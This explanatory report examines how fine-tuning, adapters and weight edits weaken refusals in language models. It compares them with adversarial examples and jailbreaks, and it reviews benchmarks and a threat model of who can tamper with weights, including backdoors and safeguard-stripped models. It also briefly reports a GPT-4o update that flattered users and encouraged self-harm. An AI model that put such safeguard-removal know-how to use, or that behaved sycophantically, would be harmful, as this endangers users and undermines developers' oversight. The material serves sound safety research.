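# Fine-tuning and weight modification as threats to deployed language models

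## Model weights, fine-tuning and safety training

A large language model is a program that generates text through calculations using numbers called weights. The weights hold most of what distinguishes one model from another, including its knowledge, its writing style and which requests it refuses. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with crime or violence, but anyone who can retrain a model or edit its weights can weaken those refusals, sometimes unintentionally. The most common way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Companies ordinarily use the same method to adapt a model to their own work.

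In one example from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, declined to give instructions for robbing a bank. After brief training on a collection of harmless text, it answered the same request with the beginnings of a numbered plan. Equally brief training on a second harmless collection left the refusal in place.

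The request was the same word for word, and only the model had changed. Much of the research on attacking machine learning systems developed around the reverse case, the adversarial example, in which an attacker slightly alters an input so that a fixed model gets it wrong. For example, shifting a few pixel values in a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it. The question here is whether that idea, and the definitions and defences researchers built on it, also describes attacks that change the model and leave the input alone.

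### Weights and next-token prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 32 layers for the 8B model and 4,096 numbers for each token. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of weights, and each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. The whole model has about 8 billion. It produces refusals through the same calculations as any other text, and its weights contain no explicit list of forbidden topics.

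After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal therefore begins as a high probability on a word like "Sorry" at the start of the answer.

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that really came next in the training text. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is

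loss = −log p(correct next token)

with the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. For each weight there is a gradient: the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. One step of gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

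new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

As a toy example, suppose a model has just read a harmful request and only three tokens could begin its answer, of which "Sorry" is the one in the training text. Suppose also that the three tokens' scores are themselves the weights, and that the learning rate is 0.5. The gradient for each score is then that token's probability, with 1 subtracted for "Sorry".

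| First token | Score before | Probability before | Gradient | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Sorry | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.76 | 1.38 | 0.39 |
| Maybe | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

One step cuts the loss from 1.41 to 0.95. "Sure" is still the most likely opening, but a few more steps would change that. If the training text began with "Sure" instead, the same arithmetic would push the scores the other way. In a real model, the scores depend on billions of weights, and the training program works backwards through the layers to find the gradient for each.

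A training step that lowers the loss on harmless text can also change the model's reply to a harmful request that never appears in that text, because the same weights help produce the reply.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, a stage they call pretraining. Fine-tuning repeats the same kind of step on far less data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ:

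minimise over Δθ: Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a user's message, sᵢ is the system prompt that comes before it, and aᵢ is the reply the trainer wants. The sum covers only the training examples and has no term to protect the model's earlier behaviour, so that behaviour lasts only to the extent that the new weights happen to preserve it.

In full fine-tuning, Δθ contains as many numbers as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much smaller substitute, which most people now call an adapter. Their method freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. For an input x, the layer now computes

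Wx + BAx

The adapter's rank is the inner dimension shared by B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they have 65,536 trainable weights, or 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million frozen weights. A rank of 8 also means the adapter can shift the layer's output along at most eight independent directions. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

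Adapters are easy to share. With GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for one customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can merge the adapter into W and either leave it there or subtract it later to recover the original model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that open sharing of adapters is now common.

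Experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, suggest that a change of 0.4% can have a large effect. On small and medium-sized datasets, a well-configured adapter learned as well as full fine-tuning did. Adapters fell behind when a dataset held more information than they could store, and in some runs when each training step used a large batch of examples. They also did worse when attached only to the attention matrices, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. For training by reward on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter was enough, which for the 8B Llama model means training about 3 million weights, compared with the model's 8 billion. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure, so two models that do equally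 well on the training task may differ on other tasks. These results complicate the comparison with adversarial examples, because research on those usually measures an attack by the size of the change, and the number of weights an attacker trains is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change.

### How safety training produces refusals

Chat models learn to refuse requests through fine-tuning. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) divide chat model training into three stages. Pretraining gives the model its abilities, instruction fine-tuning teaches it to apply them on request, and safety fine-tuning teaches it which requests to decline. A model trained only through the first two stages will attempt any instruction it is able to follow.

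The simplest form of safety training uses supervised examples. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary answers, then lowers the cross-entropy loss on those replies, as in the toy case above. The harmless pairs matter because a single word rarely shows whether a request is harmful, so the model has to respond to the combination of words. Jain and colleagues point out that "design" is innocent when the object is a bicycle, and that "bomb" is innocent in a question about history.

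Preference training works from comparisons instead. The trainer supplies two replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected; for a harmful request the preferred reply is the refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, such comparisons train a second model to score replies, and the developer then adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. A later method, direct preference optimisation, does without the scorer. It measures the model against a frozen copy of itself from before safety training, and maximises

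log σ( β[L₀(preferred) − L(preferred)] − γ[L₀(rejected) − L(rejected)] )

L₀ is the frozen copy's loss on a reply, L is the loss of the model being trained, β and γ are positive constants, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two models are identical at the start, so both brackets are zero and σ gives one half. Training can raise this value by making the refusal more probable or the harmful answer less probable. Supervised examples directly affect only the probability of the refusal.

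Both methods change the odds of one reply against another, without finding and deleting information about explosives in the weights. Jain and colleagues studied safety training mostly in small models trained on an artificial language, with checks on Llama models. They found that it made minimal changes to the weights, specialised to unsafe requests. The bank-robbery case supports the same conclusion. The harmless training text contained no plan for a robbery, so whatever went into the plan was already in the model when it still refused such requests. Cao and colleagues also found that the internal states of fine-tuned models still differed between harmful and harmless requests, even in models that now answered most of the harmful ones.

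The point has a limit. Removing a refusal makes a model willing, and a willing model can still be ignorant or wrong.

### Open-weight models, hosted models and fine-tuning services

Who can make such changes depends on where the weights are. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026), writing as head of Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes closed from open-weight models by who controls them. People can use a closed, or hosted, model only through its developer's interface. The developer can change the model, limit its use or take it offline, and can monitor what each customer does with it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter, and the developer cannot recall it.

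A model available only through its developer can become downloadable within days. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with its weights due by July 27, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights on July 27 in a download of about 1.56 terabytes, the news site Forkast reported. Until then, Moonshot could place filters between the model and its users. Someone who runs the downloaded model on their own machines can omit those filters, leaving only the safeguards trained into the weights.

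Fine-tuning services fall between prompt-only access and downloadable weights. Qi and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on it privately, and the customer gets access to the result without ever holding the weights. The provider can inspect the data beforehand and test the model afterwards, which it cannot do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy. But the customer has still changed the model's weights, even though the provider keeps them secret.

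### Measuring how far refusals have weakened

The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It depends on some choices that a bare percentage does not reveal. One is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts, with no change in the model or the attack.

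What counts as an answer matters even more. The simplest test searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and records a success whenever it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on eight kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse, without changing its weights. For one kind, keyword matching recorded 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A second language model graded the same replies for useful content and passed four, or 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one of the three target models and found that 31 only restated the request.

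Fine-tuning also makes refusals harder to detect by keyword search, because it changes how a model phrases things. One model trained by Cao and colleagues refused a dangerous request with a warning but without the original model's stock refusal sentence. A keyword search could easily have recorded that answer as a successful attack. Cao and colleagues instead had two language models classify every answer as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text, and counted only compliance as success.

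Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a graded measure to deal with empty answers. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Every refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that agrees to help and then offers nothing. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 4 for conviction scores 0.625.

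To check the measure, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies. Compared with these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 between its ranking and the human one. They suggest that the jailbreaks that most reliably produced a reply also tended to make the model less capable, which lowered the quality of its replies.

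The two measures can't be converted into each other. An average StrongREJECT score of 0.5 could mean that a model answered half the requests fully and refused the rest, or that it gave a mediocre answer to every one. Some studies use other scales. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and reported both the average and the share of answers that got a 5.

Changing a model's weights can damage its abilities as well as its refusals. StrongREJECT does not fully account for this, because a reply can look specific and convincing and still be wrong. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for modified models, therefore compares attacks only among modified models whose score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, dropped by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some models scored as highly harmful on StrongREJECT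 after losing much of the ability that would have made their help useful.

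## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started with photographs that AlexNet, an early neural network for recognising images, classified correctly. Without changing the network's weights, they altered the pixels so slightly that a viewer could hardly see the difference, and the network labelled every altered photograph in their published sample an ostrich. On a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.0065, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

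### The definition

Let f be a classifier with fixed weights θ, x an image and y its true label. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that meets three conditions:

f(x + δ; θ) ≠ y

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

the true label of x + δ is still y

The attacker chooses only the perturbation δ. Its size, measured by a norm ‖δ‖, cannot exceed the perturbation budget ε. Most work uses the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight brightness levels. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the budget on a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

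Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, state only that the altered image is close to the original and that the classifier's answer differs from the original's true label. They leave implicit the third condition, that the true label stays the same, because a change too small to notice can't turn a cat into a dog. Researchers rarely ask people to relabel the altered images. Instead, they set a small limit, ε, on the size of the change and assume the true label still applies.

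That assumption fails when ε is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can shift each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which would fool any classifier. An earlier defence had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which was possible only because the test attack was too weak.

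### Small changes in many dimensions

Szegedy and colleagues compared their alterations with random noise on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers suspected that adversarial examples are so rare among possible images that random sampling seldom finds them, but are spread so widely that almost every image has one nearby.

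Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for a simpler cause. Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Altering the image by δ changes the score by

w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ

If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every one by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each term then adds ε|wᵢ|, and the total is

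ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 2/255, the score moves by

(2/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 11.8

Suppose the attacker instead chooses each sign by tossing a coin. Most of the terms cancel, and the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε × m × √n, or about 0.03. The worst-case total is larger than this standard deviation by a factor of √n, about 388, even though both changes move every pixel value by the same two brightness levels. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, the worst-case change can raise the classifier's probability from 0.3% to 99.7%, while a typical random change would move it from 50% to only about 50.8%.

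Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating them as if they were in the neighbourhood of an image. Their fast gradient sign method sets

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

where L is the loss on the true label and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The calculation is nearly the same as in training, except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights and raises the loss instead of lowering it.

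One such step with a budget of 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network on a mixture of clean and altered digits, generating fresh alterations as the weights changed. This early form of adversarial training cut the error rate under attack to 17.9%. Training on digits with a random ±0.25 added to each pixel left the error rate at 86.2%. The linear arithmetic predicts this result, since random noise almost never resembles the worst-case alteration.

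The linear account of deep networks has held up less well than the attack it inspired. Many networks are exactly linear within separate regions of possible inputs, so if the account were right, an image and its altered version should usually fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they fell in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. Small effects can still add up over many dimensions in a function made of linear pieces, but linearity alone does not fully explain a deep network's weakness.

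### Projected gradient descent and min-max training

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several small ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL) )

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. Each step moves every pixel value by α, and the projection Π then returns any value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of eight brightness levels, a value that began at 100 always ends between 92 and 108. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, PGD can follow curves in the loss surface that a single step would miss.

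Mądry and colleagues built the attack into the goal of training:

min over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the developer's. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels. (Defenders of language models later reused this formula with changes to the weights in place of δ.)

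If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low value of the whole expression would guarantee that no change within the budget could do much harm. PGD only approximates it. To see how closely, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured, without proving it, that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

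They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |

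The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs after ordinary training, so training for resistance lowered accuracy on them by about eight points. Resistance also required a larger network. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class. Training against the one-step attack was not an adequate substitute at perturbation budgets of about this size, because networks learned to handle that attack's narrow range of alterations but still failed against PGD.

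### Transfer and non-robust features

An attacker who lacks a network's weights can compute an alteration on another network and hope that it works on the target too. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images in half and training networks on each half. Alterations computed for a network trained on the first half raised the error rate of a network trained on the second half to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the alterations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally large noise. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes nearly invisible patterns that don't depend on the image. Adding the same pattern to most natural photographs makes a network misclassify them, and the patterns also work on other networks.

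Two networks that share no training images would hardly share random defects. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that they share something they learned correctly. A feature, in their terms, is any function φ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

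average of y·φ(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change within the budget:

average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: y·φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small alteration to an image can make the feature indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such features as readily as robust ones like ears or tails.

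To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They might alter a photograph of a dog slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. When the wrong class was chosen at random for each image, the network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a harder version, they assigned every image of a given class to the same wrong class, so learning from the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%.

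The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the class they imitated. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up similar non-robust features. In a further test with five architectures, those that learned most from images altered for one network were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples.

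Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the mislabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. But they also found adversarial examples that the theory doesn't cover. They searched for alterations that fooled one network but not copies of it trained from different random starting weights. A new network trained on images altered this way scored 11.3%, close to guessing. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts restored the right label to these images about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

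Crawford and colleagues call these cases bugs, as opposed to features. On a standard network, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small perturbation budgets but almost none at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Features therefore explain most of the attacks researchers normally measure. Training the network to tolerate small worst-case changes to its weights made bugs rarer but left its features as easy to manipulate as before.

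The two groups differ more over whether training on modified data can make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues built another dataset that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network relied on, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, their network classified 42.2% of images correctly at a perturbation budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network. Non-robust features had reappeared, and the modified data was not a substitute for adversarial training.

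### Defences that failed under new attacks

Many researchers proposed alternatives to adversarial training, often reporting strong results. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker who knew the network's weights. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the gradient no longer led to them. Their new attacks broke six of these seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits that the original papers had set for attackers.

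Some of the defences added a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attackers kept that step when running the network but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences altered each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next, and the attackers averaged over many draws to solve this. One randomised defence had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under the strongest attack its designers tried, and the new attack reduced it to zero.

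The most instructive case is a defence that encoded each pixel value as a row of binary values, which its designers combined with adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made the network weaker because it hampered the attack used in training.

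There had been warning signs in the test results. An attack with many steps should never do worse than one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't. An attack that can change the image by any amount should succeed every time. If a test breaks one of these rules, the attack has probably got stuck, and its failure is not evidence that the network is robust.

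Athalye and colleagues concluded that a defence must be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the finished defence works. The defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that does. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of only two defences they examined that held up as claimed, and the claims made for the other were much weaker.

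### Certificates

A certificate avoids this contest by proving that no change within a certain distance can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one by adding random noise. Their smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

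R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and those two probabilities, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier that fits the known probabilities. Altering the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Among two-class classifiers that assign 90% of the original cloud to the right class, the one whose accuracy drops most after the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift's direction. Even that classifier assigns most of the shifted cloud to the right class until the shift reaches R. The proof requires no assumptions about the underlying network, and Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

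On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, the best noise level for each radius gave these results:

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. In an image with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly is about a third of one brightness level per value. The change of 2/255 in the linear example has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.04, just beyond the last row. The probabilities have to be estimated by repeated sampling, which slows classification and makes the certificate correct with very high probability but not with certainty. The certificate also covers only changes with a small ℓ2 norm, so it gives no assurance about a rotated photograph, for example.

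### Robust accuracy in 2026

Researchers usually compare defences without certificates on RobustBench, a public ranking of models by accuracy under attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD, a search for the nearest class boundary, and a method that needs no gradients. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, which uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The newest model dated from 2024.

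According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, correctly classifying about 74% of the test images under attack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page gives 71.1% for a 2023 model, and *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 66.1% for one from 2021. Progress since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% is larger than the difference in scores, because AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD alone. Still, more than a decade after the first adversarial examples, the best-ranked model fails under attack on about a quarter of small photographs in a ten-class problem.

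AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, which makes scores comparable but means it doesn't adapt to individual defences. A defence that happened to make all four of its attacks fail would rank too high until someone designed an attack specifically for it.

### From altered images to jailbreaks

With chat models, the same kind of attack spread to text. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* that attackers can turn a model's ability to follow instructions against its safety training, which is how many jailbreaks work. People write jailbreaks by hand or generate them with automated searches, some of which use the model's gradients much as PGD does. Under the definition used for images, x is a harmful request and the right output is a refusal. The attacker looks for a different prompt x′ that makes the same request and gets an answer.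 The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, as altering a photograph does.

The perturbation budget is much harder to apply to text. A pixel value can change from 100 to 101 with almost no effect on the picture, but text has no such small steps, because no token lies between "bicycle" and "bomb". Counting changed words doesn't help much either, because no limit on the number of edits can ensure that the right response stays the same, as a small ε does for photographs. "How do I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary programming question, but deleting its last word turns it into a question about killing a snake. Conversely, a jailbreak may surround a request with pages of fiction or translate it into another language without changing what is requested.

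The correct output is also less certain for a chat model than for an image classifier. CIFAR-10 has a label for every photograph, so a program can check each answer. Chat replies have no such labels, and the choice of judge can change the result completely, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

A robust accuracy of 74% on RobustBench applies to a stated set of image changes, within which anyone can look for a better attack, whereas a jailbreak success rate applies only to the prompts the testers tried. Certifying robustness to jailbreaks is also difficult, because a proof that no allowed change will work must specify exactly which changes are allowed.

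## What counts as a weight-level threat

A jailbreak rewrites the prompt and leaves the model as it was. In a weight-level threat, a person or a routine process replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′, and the model then behaves worse on ordinary prompts. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful if the model complies with more unsafe requests than before and largely keeps its general ability. With h as a harmfulness score on a fixed set of requests and u as a score on a test of ability, their conditions are

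h(θ′) > h(θ)

u(θ′) ≥ 0.9 × u(θ)

The figure of 0.9 is TamperBench's limit on lost ability. Behaviours other than refusal are also at stake. Li and colleagues include models that start refusing harmless requests, and new weights can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a chosen trigger. In general, h has to measure whatever the developer was trying to prevent.

Both conditions compare the modified model with the original, because a high score after modification doesn't by itself show how much the modification changed. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 on StrongREJECT before Hossain and colleagues modified it and 0.90 after the worst attack, so most of its final score predated the modification.

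### Why the model has to stay capable

Without the second condition, a search for the most harmful version of a model can end with a broken one. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on MMLU-Pro losses for Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning cut the model's score from 59% to 18%. The limit would have required a score of about 53%. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for other skills. When the score fell by a tenth or more, scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

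Real attackers may not care about a limit on capability loss. Someone who wants a model to write threatening messages, for example, doesn't need it to retain its knowledge of chemistry. Hossain and colleagues accept that the limit may not apply to every successful attack.

The ability condition is similar in purpose to the perturbation budget ε for images, which is meant to keep the right answer the same. But ε limits the size of the change, while this definition places no limit on how far the weights may move, only on the effect of moving them.

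### Who can change the weights

The possible actors differ mainly in how much of the model they control and whether anyone else can see what they did. In the table, "checkpoint" means a complete saved set of weights.

| Actor | What they can change | What the provider can still see | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | A private version, through training data and the options on offer | The data, the finished weights and later use | Yes, the provider can switch that version off |
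| Person who downloads open weights | Any weight | Nothing, unless the person publishes the result | Only the person, by returning to the original file |
| Supplier of adapters or checkpoints | The version that other people download and run | Only what the supplier publishes | Each user can, after learning of the problem |
| Insider | The weights that serve every customer | Potentially everything | Yes, from a clean backup |
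| Thief | Any weight in the stolen copy | Nothing after the theft | No |
| Developer making a routine update | The weights that serve every customer | Everything | Yes for a hosted model, no for copies already downloaded |

Customers of fine-tuning services have the least freedom, though the amount varies by provider. With OpenAI's service, they choose a base model, a training method and the examples. Thinking Machines lets customers write their own training code and loss function while the company runs the computers (*Fine-Tuning Simplified*). Providers can check the results. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, a finished model must pass tests in 13 categories of harm before deployment, and Microsoft screens the training data as well. Even so, Stanford HAI (2024) argued that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

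Developers do not always let customers fine-tune their newest models. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and that OpenAI offered it for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini but not GPT-5. Google offered it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model. OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training from January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

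AWS is instead expanding its model customization service, adding two of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models to the Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families it already supported (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models*, 2026). Checks on such a service can prevent accidents, but they do little to stop a determined customer, who can download the same open-weight model and train it elsewhere.

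*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that show the effect of releasing weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. The GPT-4o update also shows that a weight-level threat does not require an attacker, since OpenAI had full control of the model and every reason to avoid the problem, but still deployed weights that made it behave worse.

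People who modify downloaded models often share them. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July 2026 the main model-sharing website, Hugging Face, hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The site took down one advertised by its maker for offensive hacking, but left up others with similar descriptions. A takedown stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies.

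Suppliers can reach users who never meant to weaken a model. Li and colleagues point out that a supplier doesn't need access to the victim's training process and can just publish an adapter and wait for people to download and merge it. An open-weight model may also be modified several times in different countries, and Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to establish who introduced a harmful behaviour.

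*TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a way to verify that a hosted model ran as specified. It assumes an attacker inside the serving system who can alter weights, activations or prompts. A company that suspects tampering can compare the running weights with a trusted copy, but a customer sees only the replies and can't easily tell altered weights from an altered prompt.

### Accidental and malicious tampering

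Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental from malicious tampering by intent. Tampering is accidental if a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its refusals as a side effect, and malicious if the person wants harmful or unrestricted behaviour. Both could produce identical weights, so inspecting the file would not reveal the motive.

Intent affects how to read a measurement. For each pairing of a model with an attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training configurations and reported the most harmful one that met the ability limit, even when the training data was harmless. A malicious actor would also search for the most harmful result, so the figure is a fair estimate of that risk. A company adapting a model to its own work would choose the configuration that did best on that work, so the figure for harmless data probably overstates the damage the company would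 cause by accident.

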